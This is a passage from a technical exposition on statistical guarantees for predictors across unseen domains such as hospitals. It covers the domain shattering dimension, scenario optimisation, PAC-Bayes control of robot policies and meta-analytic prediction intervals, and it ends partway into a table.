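A learner must see enough hospitals that low risk there indicates low risk elsewhere. The number needed depends on how freely the predictors in the class can succeed at some hospitals and fail at others. Dwork and colleagues measure this freedom by adapting the VC dimension. A class of predictors shatters a set of domains at threshold t with margin g if, for every way of dividing the set into two parts, some predictor in the class has a risk below t − g in every domain of the first part and above t in every domain of the second. The domain shattering dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

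In an invented example with four predictors, three hospitals, t = 0.3 and g = 0.05, a risk below 0.25 is a success and a risk above 0.3 is a failure.

| Predictor | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| f₂ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| f₃ | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| f₄ | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The class shatters hospitals A and B because f₁ succeeds at both, f₂ only at A, f₃ only at B, and f₄ at neither. We therefore cannot infer from a predictor's success at A whether it succeeds at B. Hospital C cannot belong to any shattered set because no predictor has a risk above 0.3 there, so the domain shattering dimension is 2. The risk of f₄ at C, 0.28, counts as neither a success nor a failure. If f₄ also had a risk of 0.28 at B, instead of 0.35, no predictor would fail at both A and B, and the dimension would be 1.

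Shattering d domains takes at least 2^d predictors, so a class of 1,000 has a dimension of at most 9. An infinite class can also have a small dimension. If no predictor's risk differs by more than g between any two hospitals, no predictor can succeed at one and fail at another, so the dimension is at most 1 however complex the class is.

Kearns and Schapire introduced an older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, in 1994. It allows each domain its own threshold. Suppose hospital B closes, leaving A and C. With a shared threshold of t = 0.3, the dimension over A and C is 1. If C has a separate threshold of 0.19, its risks of 0.10 and 0.12 count as successes and those of 0.20 and 0.28 as failures. The class then shatters A and C, so the fat-shattering dimension is 2.

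But if every hospital can tolerate a risk of 0.3, all four predictors are acceptable at C, and a learner doesn't need to find out anything about C. In a larger class, every predictor might have a risk below 0.3 in every domain, while the risks vary freely around 0.1. The fat-shattering dimension could then be huge, even though every predictor is acceptable and the learner doesn't need to see any domains. Fixing one threshold for all domains avoids overestimating the number of domains needed in this way.

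### An upper bound on the fraction of bad domains

Let b be the fraction of new domains in which the risk of f̂ exceeds t, so that the guarantee holds at level α = 1 − b. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1−δ,

b ≤ C (d log² m + log(1/δ)) / m,

where C is a constant that they do not specify. Apart from the logarithms, the fraction of bad domains shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and a class with twice the dimension needs about twice as many domains.

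The proof turns each predictor into a partial concept, a function that gives some inputs the value 0 or 1 and is undefined on the rest. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) developed the theory of these functions in *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* to express assumptions such as "no example lies close to the boundary between the classes". Here the inputs are whole domains. The partial concept for a predictor f is 0 on domains where f's risk is below t − g, 1 where it is above t, and undefined in between. These partial concepts have VC dimension d by the definition of the domain shattering dimension.

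The learner's predictor has the value 0 on all m observed domains. The proof has to show that, with high probability, no predictor with this record has the value 1 on more than a fraction b of all domains. Like the proof for EQRM, it uses a second, imagined draw of m domains. If m is large enough compared with 1/b, the probability that such a predictor exists is at most twice the probability that some predictor has the value 0 on all the observed domains and the value 1 on more than bm/2 of the imagined ones. The proof therefore only has to bound this second probability.

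Now put all 2m domains in one pool and split them at random into an observed half and an imagined half, which gives the same probabilities as two separate draws. For one fixed pattern with more than bm/2 failures in the pool, the probability that none of them lands in the observed half is at most (1 − b/4)^m. (This step, known as symmetrisation, reduces an infinite population of domains to 2m of them.)

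Only the number of patterns is still missing. Alon and colleagues proved that a list of (2m)^(O(d log 2m)) complete patterns is enough to match every partial concept wherever it is defined. The union bound over this list gives

Pr_S{ misleading first draw } ≤ 2 × (2m)^(O(d log 2m)) × (1 − b/4)^m,

and solving for the b that makes the right side equal to δ yields the theorem. It is the argument for 1,000 predictors again, with patterns of success and failure in place of predictors. The logarithm is squared because filling in undefined values can take more patterns than an ordinary class with the same VC dimension would have.

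This success does not contradict Alon and colleagues' result that picking a concept that fits the data can fail badly for partial concepts, because they count an undefined value as an error. Their simplest example is the class of all functions that are 0 on exactly half of a large set of points and undefined on the other half. Its VC dimension is 0, but a learner that has to choose a function from the class after seeing few examples will probably choose one that is undefined on many of the points it is tested on. For domains, an undefined value means a risk between t − g and t, which still meets the threshold, so every function in their example would correspond to an acceptable predictor.

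The proof covers every predictor in the class at once, so the guarantee holds for any predictor whose true risk is below t − g at all observed hospitals, regardless of how it was produced, as long as t and g were fixed in advance. The assumption that f* exists is needed only to ensure that min-max training will find such a predictor, so a team that finds one does not need to assume that f* exists.

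The min-max rule uses neither t nor g. If the best achievable risk stays the same, raising t widens the margin, which can reduce d but not increase it. The same trained predictor therefore satisfies a range of guarantees, and a looser threshold allows a stronger guarantee on the fraction of domains.

### Why the formula cannot size a study

The class of four predictors in the table has d = 2. For α = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound with C = 1 would require about 980 hospitals, while the simple bound for finite classes requires 42. C may be larger than 1, since the proof multiplies the log(1/δ) term by at least 4. With 30 hospitals and C = 1, the upper bound would guarantee only that at most 87% of new hospitals are bad.

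Dwork and colleagues note that the dimension, like the VC dimension, is also generally difficult to compute. It depends on the whole family of possible hospitals, which nobody can list. The theorem therefore shows how the number of domains needed grows with the complexity of the problem, but investigators who want a number for a particular study should use the finite-class bound or a held-out test.

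### A lower bound and its conditions

No learner can do much better on the hardest problems of a given dimension. Dwork and colleagues prove this by giving each shattered domain a twin in which the predictors that failed succeed, and vice versa. The construction uses an easy domain where every predictor in the class is always right, such as a single patient on whom they all agree. With probability λ = (t − g)/(1 − t), an example in the twin of hospital A is drawn from A and its label is reversed. Otherwise, it is drawn from the easy domain. The risk of a predictor f in the twin is therefore λ(1 − R(f, A)).

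With t = 0.3 and g = 0.05, λ is about 0.357. Predictor f₁ has a risk of 0.10 at A but 0.32 in the twin, where it fails. Predictor f₄ has a risk of 0.40 at A but 0.21 in the twin, where it succeeds. No predictor, inside or outside the class, can have a risk below 0.263 in both.

A coin toss for each of the d shattered domains decides whether the hard population Q contains that domain or its twin. Some predictor in the class succeeds in all the resulting domains, because the class shatters the original ones. The easy domain has probability 1 − 4b, and the remaining 4b is spread evenly over the other d. A learner that has not seen a pair must guess which member Q contains, and is wrong about half the time. To keep the fraction of bad domains down to b, it must see about half of the d pairs. Draws from them are rare, so this takes at least d/(16b) domains. The full result, for δ below 1/4, is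 that b is at least a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/m, unless b is bounded below by a constant.

The lower bound is not an exact converse of the upper bound, for two reasons. First, it applies to a slightly enlarged family of domains, which includes the easy domain and the twins. Without some enlargement the claim would be false, because if no two hospitals ever produced the same inputs, a learner that knew the possible hospitals could prepare the right answers for each one in advance and would not need to observe any, however large d was. Second, the lower bound applies to learners that must achieve a lower risk than the upper bound guarantees. In the numerical example, they must achieve a risk below 0.263, while the upper bound guarantees only 0.3.

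The two bounds match up to a factor of log² m and constants, but these can be large. For d = 100 and b = 0.1, the lower bound rules out learning from fewer than 63 domains, whereas the upper bound with C = 1 is about 140,000. The lower bound also assumes that the learner gets no data from the new domain. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether unlabelled records from a new hospital, which are often cheap to collect, would reduce the number of hospitals needed for training.

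### From learning in one domain to learning across domains

A class that is learnable in a single domain is also learnable across domains, provided the margin is positive. Dwork and colleagues show that

d = O(V log(1/g)).

To see why, suppose the class shatters k domains. This takes 2^k predictors, any two of which differ in risk by more than g in at least one domain. We can replace each domain with a dataset of about k/g² examples that reproduces the risks of all these predictors to within g/2. Any two predictors must then give different answers on at least one example in the combined data. But a class with VC dimension V can label the roughly k²/g² examples in only about (k²/(g²V))^V ways, ignoring constants. This must be at least 2^k, so k is at most of order V log(1/g).

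The factor log(1/g) is sometimes unavoidable, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1, such as the cut-off rules for a blood marker. Dwork and colleagues construct domains for such a class in which half the patients are easy and the correct labels of the others alternate between ill and healthy as the marker rises. Each small move of the cut-off pushes the error rate from just below 0.3 to just above it, or back again. They vary the pattern of alternation between domains so that each combination of successes and failures results from some cut-off. Adding a domain doubles the number of combinations and makes the steps smaller. Their construction gives at least four shattered domains at a margin of 0.01 and seven at 0.001, and the number grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero.

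Without a margin, even very simple classes may not be learnable in this way. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions for Robust Domain Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion for predictors that output a set of possible labels. They define a VC dimension over domains with a single threshold and no margin. If this dimension is a finite d₀, on the order of (d₀ + log(1/δ))/ε² domains are necessary and sufficient to estimate, for every predictor at once, the fraction of domains in which it fails to within ε. This bound has ε² where the finite-class bound has 1−α, because it covers predictors that fail in some of the observed domains as well as those that fail in none.

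The loss is the highest rate, over all labels, at which the set omits a label when it is correct. For linear predictors with one feature, the dimension is at most twice the number of labels. With two or more features it is infinite, so no number of domains gives accurate estimates for every possible Q. In the construction, a window slides along in small steps, and each step moves selected domains just above or just below the threshold. With many domains the steps have to be tiny, and a margin would stop domains this close to the threshold from counting.

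Restricting the domains also helps. Tsibulsky and colleagues show that a finite number of domains is enough if, for each label, the features are normally distributed, with a covariance matrix that differs between domains only in scale. But investigators would have to justify that assumption for unseen hospitals, whereas a margin only requires them to accept a somewhat higher threshold.

For large neural networks, the link to VC dimension is no more usable than the covering-number bound for EQRM, because the VC dimension also typically grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. Real domains often resemble one another, so the domain shattering dimension may be far smaller, but nobody has measured it.

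### Fewer labelled examples, but not fewer domains

The min-max rule needs a lot of labelled data because it requires accurate estimates of every predictor's risk in every observed domain. The total number of labelled examples is on the order of m × V, with constants that depend on the margins. The rule is also sensitive to a single bad domain. If 40% of the diagnoses recorded at one hospital are wrong at random, every predictor has an error rate of at least 0.4 there, and the learner chooses its predictor mainly by the results at that hospital.

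In a 2026 paper mainly about adversarially chosen domains, Dwork and colleagues reduce the number of labelled examples needed for randomly sampled ones by allowing the chosen predictor to exceed the threshold in a small fraction φ of the observed domains. For a constant φ, such as 0.05, the total falls to about V, again up to logarithms and factors that depend on the margins, and no longer grows with m. They still assume that some predictor does well in all the domains, so the tolerance alone does not solve the problem of the hospital with bad records.

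One of their two algorithms shows where the saving comes from. It repeatedly picks one of the observed domains at random and draws a small batch of labelled examples from it. It then checks whether each predictor in the class has an error rate on the batch above a cut-off halfway between the risk that f* achieves and the risk allowed to the chosen predictor. After enough batches, it returns the predictor whose error rate exceeded the cut-off least often. A predictor that fails in more than a fraction φ of the domains will exceed the cut-off noticeably more often than f*. The number of batches needed to detect this difference depends on φ and V but not on m, much as the size of an opinion poll does not depend on the size of the country. If m is large, the algorithm may never request a record from some of the hospitals.

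The reduction in labelled data depends on how many failures the team tolerates. In the 2026 bounds, the amount of data needed is proportional to m divided by one more than the number of permitted failures, rounded down. With 1,000 hospitals and 50 permitted failures, this factor is 19 instead of 1,000. With 30 hospitals and one permitted failure, it is 15 instead of 30. The comparison with min-max training relies on existing analyses of the two procedures, and Dwork and colleagues point out that the higher figure is not a proven minimum for sampled domains.

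The batches establish only that the chosen predictor does well in most of the observed domains. A second theorem extends this to new ones. With confidence 1−δ, every predictor that has a risk above t − η in at most a fraction φ of the observed domains has a risk above t in at most a fraction

φ + C(√(φa) + a), with a = (d log²(2m) + log(2/δ))/m,

of all domains. Here η is a margin between the two thresholds, and d is the domain shattering dimension at threshold t with margin η/2. At φ = 0 this reduces to the form of the 2025 bound.

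The 2026 result does not reduce the number of hospitals needed, because the number of observed domains must still be large compared with d for a to be small. The tolerated fraction φ also adds to the fraction of new domains that may fail. With φ = 0.05, a team cannot use this bound to certify more than 95% of hospitals, however many it observes. Certifying a higher percentage requires a smaller φ, and the amount of labelled data needed grows in proportion to 1/φ. The method is therefore most useful where hospitals are plentiful and diagnoses are expensive to confirm. In the 30-hospital example, it would roughly halve the labelling but would not solve the shortage of hospitals.

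## Guarantees for decisions and robot policies optimised on sampled environments

The bounds based on the domain shattering dimension cover every predictor that does well in all the observed domains, but their constants are unknown. A theorem used in control engineering has no unknown constants. It covers only the best solution to a convex problem, where the average of any two acceptable solutions is also acceptable.

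The theorem comes from engineering design under uncertainty. An aircraft controller, for example, has to meet its requirements at infinitely many combinations of weight and wind speed, and no computer can check them all. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proposed drawing m combinations at random and finding the best design that meets the requirements in all m. They applied this method, called the scenario approach, to control problems in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006). Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) describe the approach as accepting robustness against the large majority of situations instead of all of them.

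Allowing a design to fail in a small fraction of situations can greatly improve its objective value. In an example by Calafiore and Campi, the goal is to minimise x, which must be at least 1,000,000 in one millionth of all situations and at least 0 in the rest. The smallest possible x is 1,000,000 if the design must cover every situation, but 0 if it may fail in slightly more than a millionth of them.

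### Why the number of decision variables matters

Here, each sampled situation is a domain, and a design violates a domain if it breaks the requirement there. Let p be the number of quantities the designer can adjust, and let V be the fraction of new domains that the finished design violates.

A support domain is a sampled domain whose removal would change the best design. In a convex problem with p adjustable quantities, there are at most p support domains, however many domains are sampled.

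This fact extends the lottery argument about the 31st hospital. Suppose the design based on m domains violates one more domain. Adding that domain to the problem would change the best design, so it is a support domain among the m + 1. At most p of the m + 1 are support domains, and each domain is equally likely to come last, so

E_S[V] ≤ p/(m + 1).

With p = 1, this bound equals the 1/31 from the original lottery. Calafiore and Campi proved the bound in 2005 and used Markov's inequality to turn it into a training-conditional guarantee, which requires m ≥ p/((1−α)δ) − 1 domains.

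A union bound over groups of domains does better. For any group of p domains chosen in advance, the other m−p domains act as a fresh test of the design based on that group. If the design fails in more than a fraction 1−α of all domains, it passes this test with probability below α^(m−p). There are C(m, p) groups, so the probability that the final design fails in more than a fraction 1−α of all domains is at most C(m, p) α^(m−p).

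Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replaced this with the best possible bound:

Pr_S{ V > 1−α } ≤ Σ C(m, i) (1−α)^i α^(m−i), with i running from 0 to p−1.

The right side is the probability of at most p−1 failures in m independent trials that each fail with probability 1−α. Optimising p quantities therefore takes as many domains as testing a fixed predictor and allowing p−1 failures. For p = 3, α = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, that is again 61 domains.

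The bound is an equality for fully supported problems, in which exactly p domains determine the design. The proof starts with V_p, the violation of a design based on only p domains. Among m domains, a given group of p determines the design when the other m−p all satisfy the design based on that group. If V_p = v, the probability of this is (1−v)^(m−p). Exactly one group determines the design, so the probabilities for all the groups add up to 1:

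C(m, p) E[(1−V_p)^(m−p)] = 1, for every m ≥ p.

The only distribution that satisfies all these equations is Pr(V_p ≤ v) = v^p. Restricting the same calculation to v > 1−α gives the binomial sum. If fewer than p domains determine the design, the sum is still an upper bound.

For example, Campi and Garatti draw the narrowest strip around 1,650 random points in a plane. The strip has three parameters (slope, height and width), so with confidence of about 0.99999 it contains at least 99% of the distribution. The strip problem is fully supported. The smallest disk around the points also has three parameters, but two points at opposite ends of a diameter can determine it alone, so the true confidence is higher than the three-parameter bound gives.

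The number of decision variables plays the same role here as the VC dimension does in learning theory. Calafiore and Campi point out that their approach does not require estimating a VC dimension for each new problem and works even where the VC dimension is infinite. But the guarantee covers only the optimal design, so it does not extend to other designs, even those that satisfy the constraints in every sampled domain.

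### Minimising the largest risk over domains

Finding the predictor whose highest risk is lowest fits this form. If θ stands for the predictor's coefficients, the problem is to

minimise t over θ and t, subject to R(f_θ, D_i) ≤ t for i = 1, …, m.

The threshold t counts as an adjustable quantity, so a predictor with 10 coefficients gives p = 11. The problem is convex if the loss is convex in the coefficients, because an average of convex functions is convex. Linear predictors with squared or logistic loss meet this condition. The optimal t is the chosen predictor's highest risk among the observed domains, and V is the fraction of new domains in which its risk exceeds t.

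For α = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the binomial sum is 0.0502 at 166 domains and 0.0477 at 167, so 167 domains are enough. The union bound over groups would require 527 domains, and the 2005 bound would require 2,199. With 30 hospitals, the theorem guarantees only that risk is no higher than the highest observed value in half of all hospitals, compared with 90.5% for a predictor fixed in advance.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to error rates, because 0–1 loss is not convex. Logistic loss with base-2 logarithms is convex and can be used instead. It is at least 1 for every wrong diagnosis and never negative, so a hospital's average logistic loss is at least its error rate. A certificate that the average loss is at most 0.3 therefore also certifies that the error rate is at most 0.3, though the true error rate may be much lower.

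Holding out 29 of the 167 hospitals for testing would give the same level and confidence without requiring convexity, but the scenario approach lets the team train on every hospital.

One hospital with unreliable records can raise the threshold for all the others. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues, 2013) restates a version of the theorem that lets the designer discard r sampled domains after seeing them. The sum then runs to r + p − 1 and is multiplied by C(r + p − 1, r) to account for the choice of which domains to discard. Allowing the designer to discard one hospital raises the number of sampled hospitals required from 167 to 224.

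The number of domains required grows roughly in proportion to p, and a linear predictor with 1,000 coefficients would need about 10,500. Grammatico (2016) notes that the sample size depends on Helly's dimension, the largest possible number of support constraints. The number of decision variables is only an upper bound on Helly's dimension, and Grammatico derives tighter upper bounds for problems with certain structures.

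Chamanbaz and colleagues avoid large optimisation problems by finding the best design for a small sample of domains, testing it on fresh ones, and starting again with a larger sample if it fails on any of them. With at most ten rounds, α = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, each test uses 55 to 57 domains. Every round needs new domains for both design and testing, which is easy with a simulator but hard when the domains are hospitals. They demonstrated the method on a controller for the read/write head of a hard disk drive.

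### Neural networks and measured risks

Without convexity, the number of adjustable quantities gives little indication of how many domains a learner needs. The memorising classifiers described earlier, each always right at a short list of hospitals and always wrong elsewhere, can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Choosing a classifier then means choosing a single number, and the threshold is a second adjustable quantity, so p = 2. The formula would require 46 hospitals, yet the learner could pick a classifier that is right at all 46 and wrong almost everywhere else.

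Neural networks are not convex in their weights. Removing any one training domain also usually changes the weights a little, so every domain may be a support domain. Later researchers developed a scenario theory for nonconvex decisions, cited in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020). A simpler option, which keeps the convex theorem applicable, is to train most of a network on other data, freeze that part, and fit only a small final layer to the sampled domains.

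The theorem also assumes that the learner knows each domain's risk exactly. If every hospital supplies 500 patients, the learner can only minimise the highest measured risk. The measured risks are also independent draws, so the theorem still applies, but its guarantee covers measured risk instead of exact risk. With 167 hospitals and 95% confidence, at most 10% of hospitals would measure a risk above the threshold on 500 new patients.

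The step from measured to true risks is the same as for a fixed predictor, because this predictor was chosen without using data from the new hospital's patients. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that at most 10.3% of hospitals have a true risk more than 0.06 above the threshold.

### PAC-Bayes control

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) gives guarantees for robot policies, including neural networks. A policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. The domain is an environment, such as a field of obstacles or an object to pick up, and the new environment comes from the same unknown distribution as the m sampled ones. Running a policy in an environment produces a cost between 0 and 1. In the basic version, the environment determines everything random about a run, so one run gives the policy's exact cost in that environment.

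The method chooses a probability distribution P over policies, and the robot draws its policy from P. Before seeing the sampled environments, the designer must fix another distribution, the prior P₀. The prior need not be accurate, since a poor one weakens the guarantee without making it false. The bound depends on how far P moves from the prior, which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures:

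KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P_j log(P_j / P₀_j), summed over the policies j.

If the prior is uniform over N policies, moving all the weight to one policy gives a divergence of log N, the term that also appears in the finite-class bound. Spreading the weight evenly over the best half of the policies gives a divergence of only log 2.

Write C(P) for the expected cost in a new environment and Ĉ(P) for the average cost in the sampled ones. With confidence 1−δ, for every P at once,

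C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

Training minimises the right side, so the learner moves away from the prior only when this lowers the observed cost enough.

The proof goes through a tighter inequality. Let kl(a‖b) be the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. For one policy fixed in advance, exp(m × kl(Ĉ‖C)) averages at most 2√m over draws of the environments. Averaging over policies drawn from the prior keeps this limit, because the prior does not depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, the average over the prior is then at most 2√m/δ with confidence 1−δ. Switching from P₀ to P adds at most the divergence between them, which gives

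kl(Ĉ(P)‖C(P)) ≤ (KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√m/δ)) / m.

Majumdar and colleagues train with the square-root form and compute the final guarantee from the tighter form. The difference matters for small samples. With 100 environments and 99% confidence, the square-root term is at least 0.195 even if P equals the prior, while the tighter form could give a bound as low as 0.073 if no sampled run failed.

For neural networks, P and P₀ are normal distributions over the weights. If their variances are equal, moving one weight by one standard deviation of the prior adds 0.5 to the divergence. The bound therefore depends on how far training moves the weights, not directly on how many weights there are.

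### What a bound on expected cost means

The theorem bounds the average cost over environments. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability that the robot collides in a new environment. With a graded cost, such as the fraction of a route left unfinished, the average does not determine how often the robot fails.

Even with a cost of 0 or 1, the guarantee averages over the robot's random choice of policy. A 10% failure probability means that a fixed policy succeeds in 90% of environments, but a random one could instead have a 10% chance of failing in every environment. By Markov's inequality, at most 20% of environments can have a failure probability of 0.5 or more. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that users may prefer a deterministic policy where safety is critical, and leave such policies to future work.

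### Guarantees compared with measured failures

All the guarantees in the table hold with 99% confidence, and all the costs are 0 or 1.

| Task | Sampled environments | Guaranteed limit on failures | Measured failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles, 50 candidate policies | 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Avoiding obstacles, 50 candidate policies | 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Avoiding obstacles, 50 candidate policies | 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |
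| Avoiding obstacles, 10 continuous parameters | 100 | 22.4% | 7.5% |
| Grasping objects, neural network | 2,000 | 29.4% | 18.0% |
| Flying a drone between obstacles | 1,000 | 11.4% | 2 of 20 flights |

In the obstacle task, a simulated wheeled robot drives at constant speed among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders and steers using a distance sensor. Majumdar and colleagues estimated the true failure rates from 100,000 further environments. Optimising on more environments brought the guarantee closer to the true rate but hardly changed the rate itself. The policy with 10 continuous parameters failed less often than the one built from 50 candidates but had a weaker guarantee, so a designer choosing between them by their guarantees would have picked the one that failed more often.

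In a grasping experiment, a simulated robot arm used camera images to pick up objects from a public collection of more than 50,000 shapes. The policy failed on 180 of 1,000 new objects. An exact binomial bound computed from that test alone limits the failure rate to about 21% with 99% confidence, well below the 29.4% PAC-Bayes bound. However, the PAC-Bayes bound needed only the 2,000 training objects, without the 1,000 extra ones used in the test.

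The same network trained without the KL term failed on about 22% of the test objects. The difference of four percentage points is roughly two standard errors and comes from only one trained policy of each kind, so it is weak evidence that the KL term improves performance.

The drone experiment is the only test outside a simulator. Majumdar and colleagues trained the drone's policy in simulation, then flew the drone in a netted area with real obstacles. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-tracking system located the obstacles and a computer calculated what a sensor would have detected. The drone failed in 2 of 20 flights, which is consistent with the guaranteed limit of 11.4% but also with a true failure rate of 28%. The theorem covers new simulated environments. Applying it to the netted area also requires assuming that the real drone and obstacles behave like the simulated ones.

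### Learning a set of plausible distributions

The scenario approach and PAC-Bayes control both evaluate candidate decisions in the sampled environments. Li and colleagues instead use the samples to learn their set of plausible distributions without using the loss, then choose the decision with the best worst case over that set.

To learn the set, the method represents each distribution as a point in a space where distance measures how much two distributions differ. A kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two data points, defines this space. Each distribution's point is the average of the kernel's representations of its data. The method then fits a ball around the points for the observed domains, balancing the ball's size against how far any excluded points lie from it. A parameter ν between 0 and 1 limits the fraction left outside, so at ν = 0.1 the ball contains at least 90%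 of the observed domains. Excluding a few unusual domains can make the decision much less cautious.

If the observed distributions are known exactly, a new distribution D satisfies, with confidence 1−δ,

Pr_D[D lies outside the enlarged ball] ≤ ν + (2/γ)(B√C + B₀)/√m + √(log(1/δ)/(2m)).

Here γ is an amount added to the squared radius, C is the largest similarity the kernel can assign between a point and itself, and B and B₀ are constants. The highest expected loss over the enlarged ball therefore serves as the threshold t, with α equal to 1 minus the right side. The guarantee holds for every decision at once, so a manager who rejects the optimal decision still has a guarantee for the one chosen instead.

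The theorem gives no numerical values for B and B₀, so nobody can compute the level from it directly. The last term alone is 0.22 for 30 domains at 95% confidence, which rules out certifying more than 78% of new domains. Certifying 90% requires more than 150 domains, even if ν is close to zero.

In practice, investigators know each domain only through a sample. Li and colleagues bound the resulting errors in the ball's centre and radius. The bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n but grow quickly with the number of domains. With 30 hospitals and 500 patients each, the bound on the error in the centre is above 10 if its unspecified constant is 1. Under the commonly used Gaussian kernel, no two distributions are more than 2 apart, so a bound of this size is uninformative.

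Li and colleagues also state that the bound on the probability of a new distribution falling outside the ball stays the same when the ball is built from finite samples. They conclude that, in the limit of many domains, the ball contains a new distribution with probability at least 1−ν, even if the sample from each domain stays small. A simple counterexample shows that this is not true in general.

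Suppose each hospital records one yes-or-no outcome for 15 patients. The true rate of "yes" is 0.5 in 83% of hospitals, 0.1 in 8.5% and 0.9 in 8.5%. With ν = 0.1 and very many hospitals, the learned set is the range from 2/15 to 13/15, or about 0.13 to 0.87. Fewer than 10% of hospitals have a measured rate outside this range, but 17% have a true rate outside it. The learned range is too narrow because many hospitals with a true rate of 0.9 measure 13/15 or less by chance.

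The gap matters less with larger samples. The squared distance between a distribution's true and measured points is at most C/n on average, so for a Gaussian kernel and 500 patients the typical distance is about 0.045 or less. Enlarging the ball by somewhat more than this would cover most of the sampling error, but would also make the decision more cautious.

The experiments measure the quality of the decisions. In a simulated stocking problem with two products and 20 observed demand distributions, each with 200 to 500 samples, the new method had an average cost of −20.66 (a profit) over 100 new distributions, compared with 8.25 for using the pooled data and −18.04 for using the worst mixture of the observed distributions. With two observed distributions and small samples, the new method was slightly worse than the worst-mixture rule, at 35.26 against 35.00.

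On real sales of five coffee products, with each product in turn treated as new, the method had the lowest cost for four. Its margins over the next-best method were about 1% or less, and the experimenters chose each method's settings for the best overall performance on these same tests. The results for both problems are average costs, so they do not show how often a new distribution fell outside the learned set or how often its expected loss exceeded the threshold in the guarantee.

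## Domains worse than any observed: what extra assumptions allow

Suppose only ten hospitals had tested the classifier, each on 500 patients, and measured error rates of 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.21. Counting these results gives 95% confidence that at least about 74% (0.05^(1/10)) of hospitals would measure an error rate of at most 0.21 in such a test. A health ministry that wants a threshold for 95% or 99% of hospitals needs, in addition to these ten results, an assumption about hospitals worse than any of the ten. It could assume that the risk distribution has a particular shape, that a smoothed estimate of it remains accurate beyond the largest observed risk, or that the same causal mechanism produces the labels everywhere.

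### A normal risk distribution

Medical statisticians face the same problem in meta-analysis, which combines separate studies of one question. In a random-effects meta-analysis the true effect varies from study to study, and analysts usually assume that it follows a normal distribution. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, used this assumption to predict the true effect in a new study. With hospitals in place of studies and error rates in place of effects, their prediction interval is

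μ̂ ± c √(τ̂² + SE²).

Here μ̂ is the estimated average of the true error rates, SE is its standard error, and τ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the true rates across hospitals. The multiplier c is a quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 2 degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal, which partly accounts for the error in τ̂. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* (2018) describes this choice as an ad hoc modification.

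The rates measured at the ten hospitals average 0.12 and have a variance of 0.00187, but about 0.00021 of this variance comes from having only 500 patients at each hospital. Subtracting it leaves τ̂² = 0.00166, so τ̂ is about 0.041. The standard error of the average is √(0.00187/10), or 0.014, and the square root in the formula is 0.043. The ministry needs only an upper limit, so for a 95% level it uses 1.86, the 0.95-quantile of Student's t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom. The threshold is 0.12 + 1.86 × 0.043 = 0.20.

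The normal model gives a 95% probability that an eleventh hospital's true rate is at most 0.20. The lottery argument gives a lower probability, 10/11 or 91%, that its measured rate is at most 0.21, the highest rate measured at the first ten.

Both figures are marginal guarantees. For a training-conditional guarantee, the ministry can use the standard tolerance limit for a normal distribution, which for ten observations is the average of the measured rates plus 2.91 standard deviations. This gives a threshold of 0.25 for 95% of hospitals with 95% confidence. Counting, which doesn't assume normality, would require 59 hospitals instead of ten for the same level and confidence.

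Higgins and colleagues assumed a normal distribution because they found no satisfactory way to predict without assuming some shape, but they call normality "a strong assumption" that is usually made without convincing evidence. Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite variance, but it guarantees only that at least 95% of true values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. Even if the mean and standard deviation were exactly 0.12 and 0.041, the upper limit would be 0.30.

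More flexible distribution shapes need more data than most studies have. One method that Higgins and colleagues discuss fits a distribution concentrated on a few separate values, which gives unrealistic predictions. Another uses the data to determine how far the shape may depart from normal, but a small number of studies provides little information about that.

Their example uses 14 studies comparing how well people with and without eating disorders switch between tasks. The 95% interval for the average difference was 0.19 to 0.53 in standardised units, but the prediction interval for a new study was −0.01 to 0.74, which includes zero. In a Bayesian version, replacing the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one raised the upper limit from 0.84 to 0.89, while changing the prior assumption about the spread lowered it to 0.73. At the 95% level, uncertainty about the spread mattered more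 than the shape of the tail.

### The probability of acceptable performance in a new population

The same model can estimate how likely a predictor is to meet a fixed standard somewhere new. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, did this for two clinical models. (The first author is Kym Snell, not the Snell of *Quantile Risk Control*.)

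They called performance good if the C statistic was at least 0.7 and the calibration slope was between 0.9 and 1.1. The C statistic measures how often a model ranks a pair of patients correctly, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme.

One model predicted deaths among 7,435 women with breast cancer in eight countries. The researchers left out one country at a time, fitted the model to the other seven, and tested it on the one left out. The other model diagnosed deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot) from a patient's sex, recent surgery and calf swelling. They tested it in the same way on 12 studies with 10,002 patients. The table shows the results for different ways of setting the model's baseline risk in the new population.

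| Model | Baseline risk | Average slope | 95% prediction interval for slope | Probability of good performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
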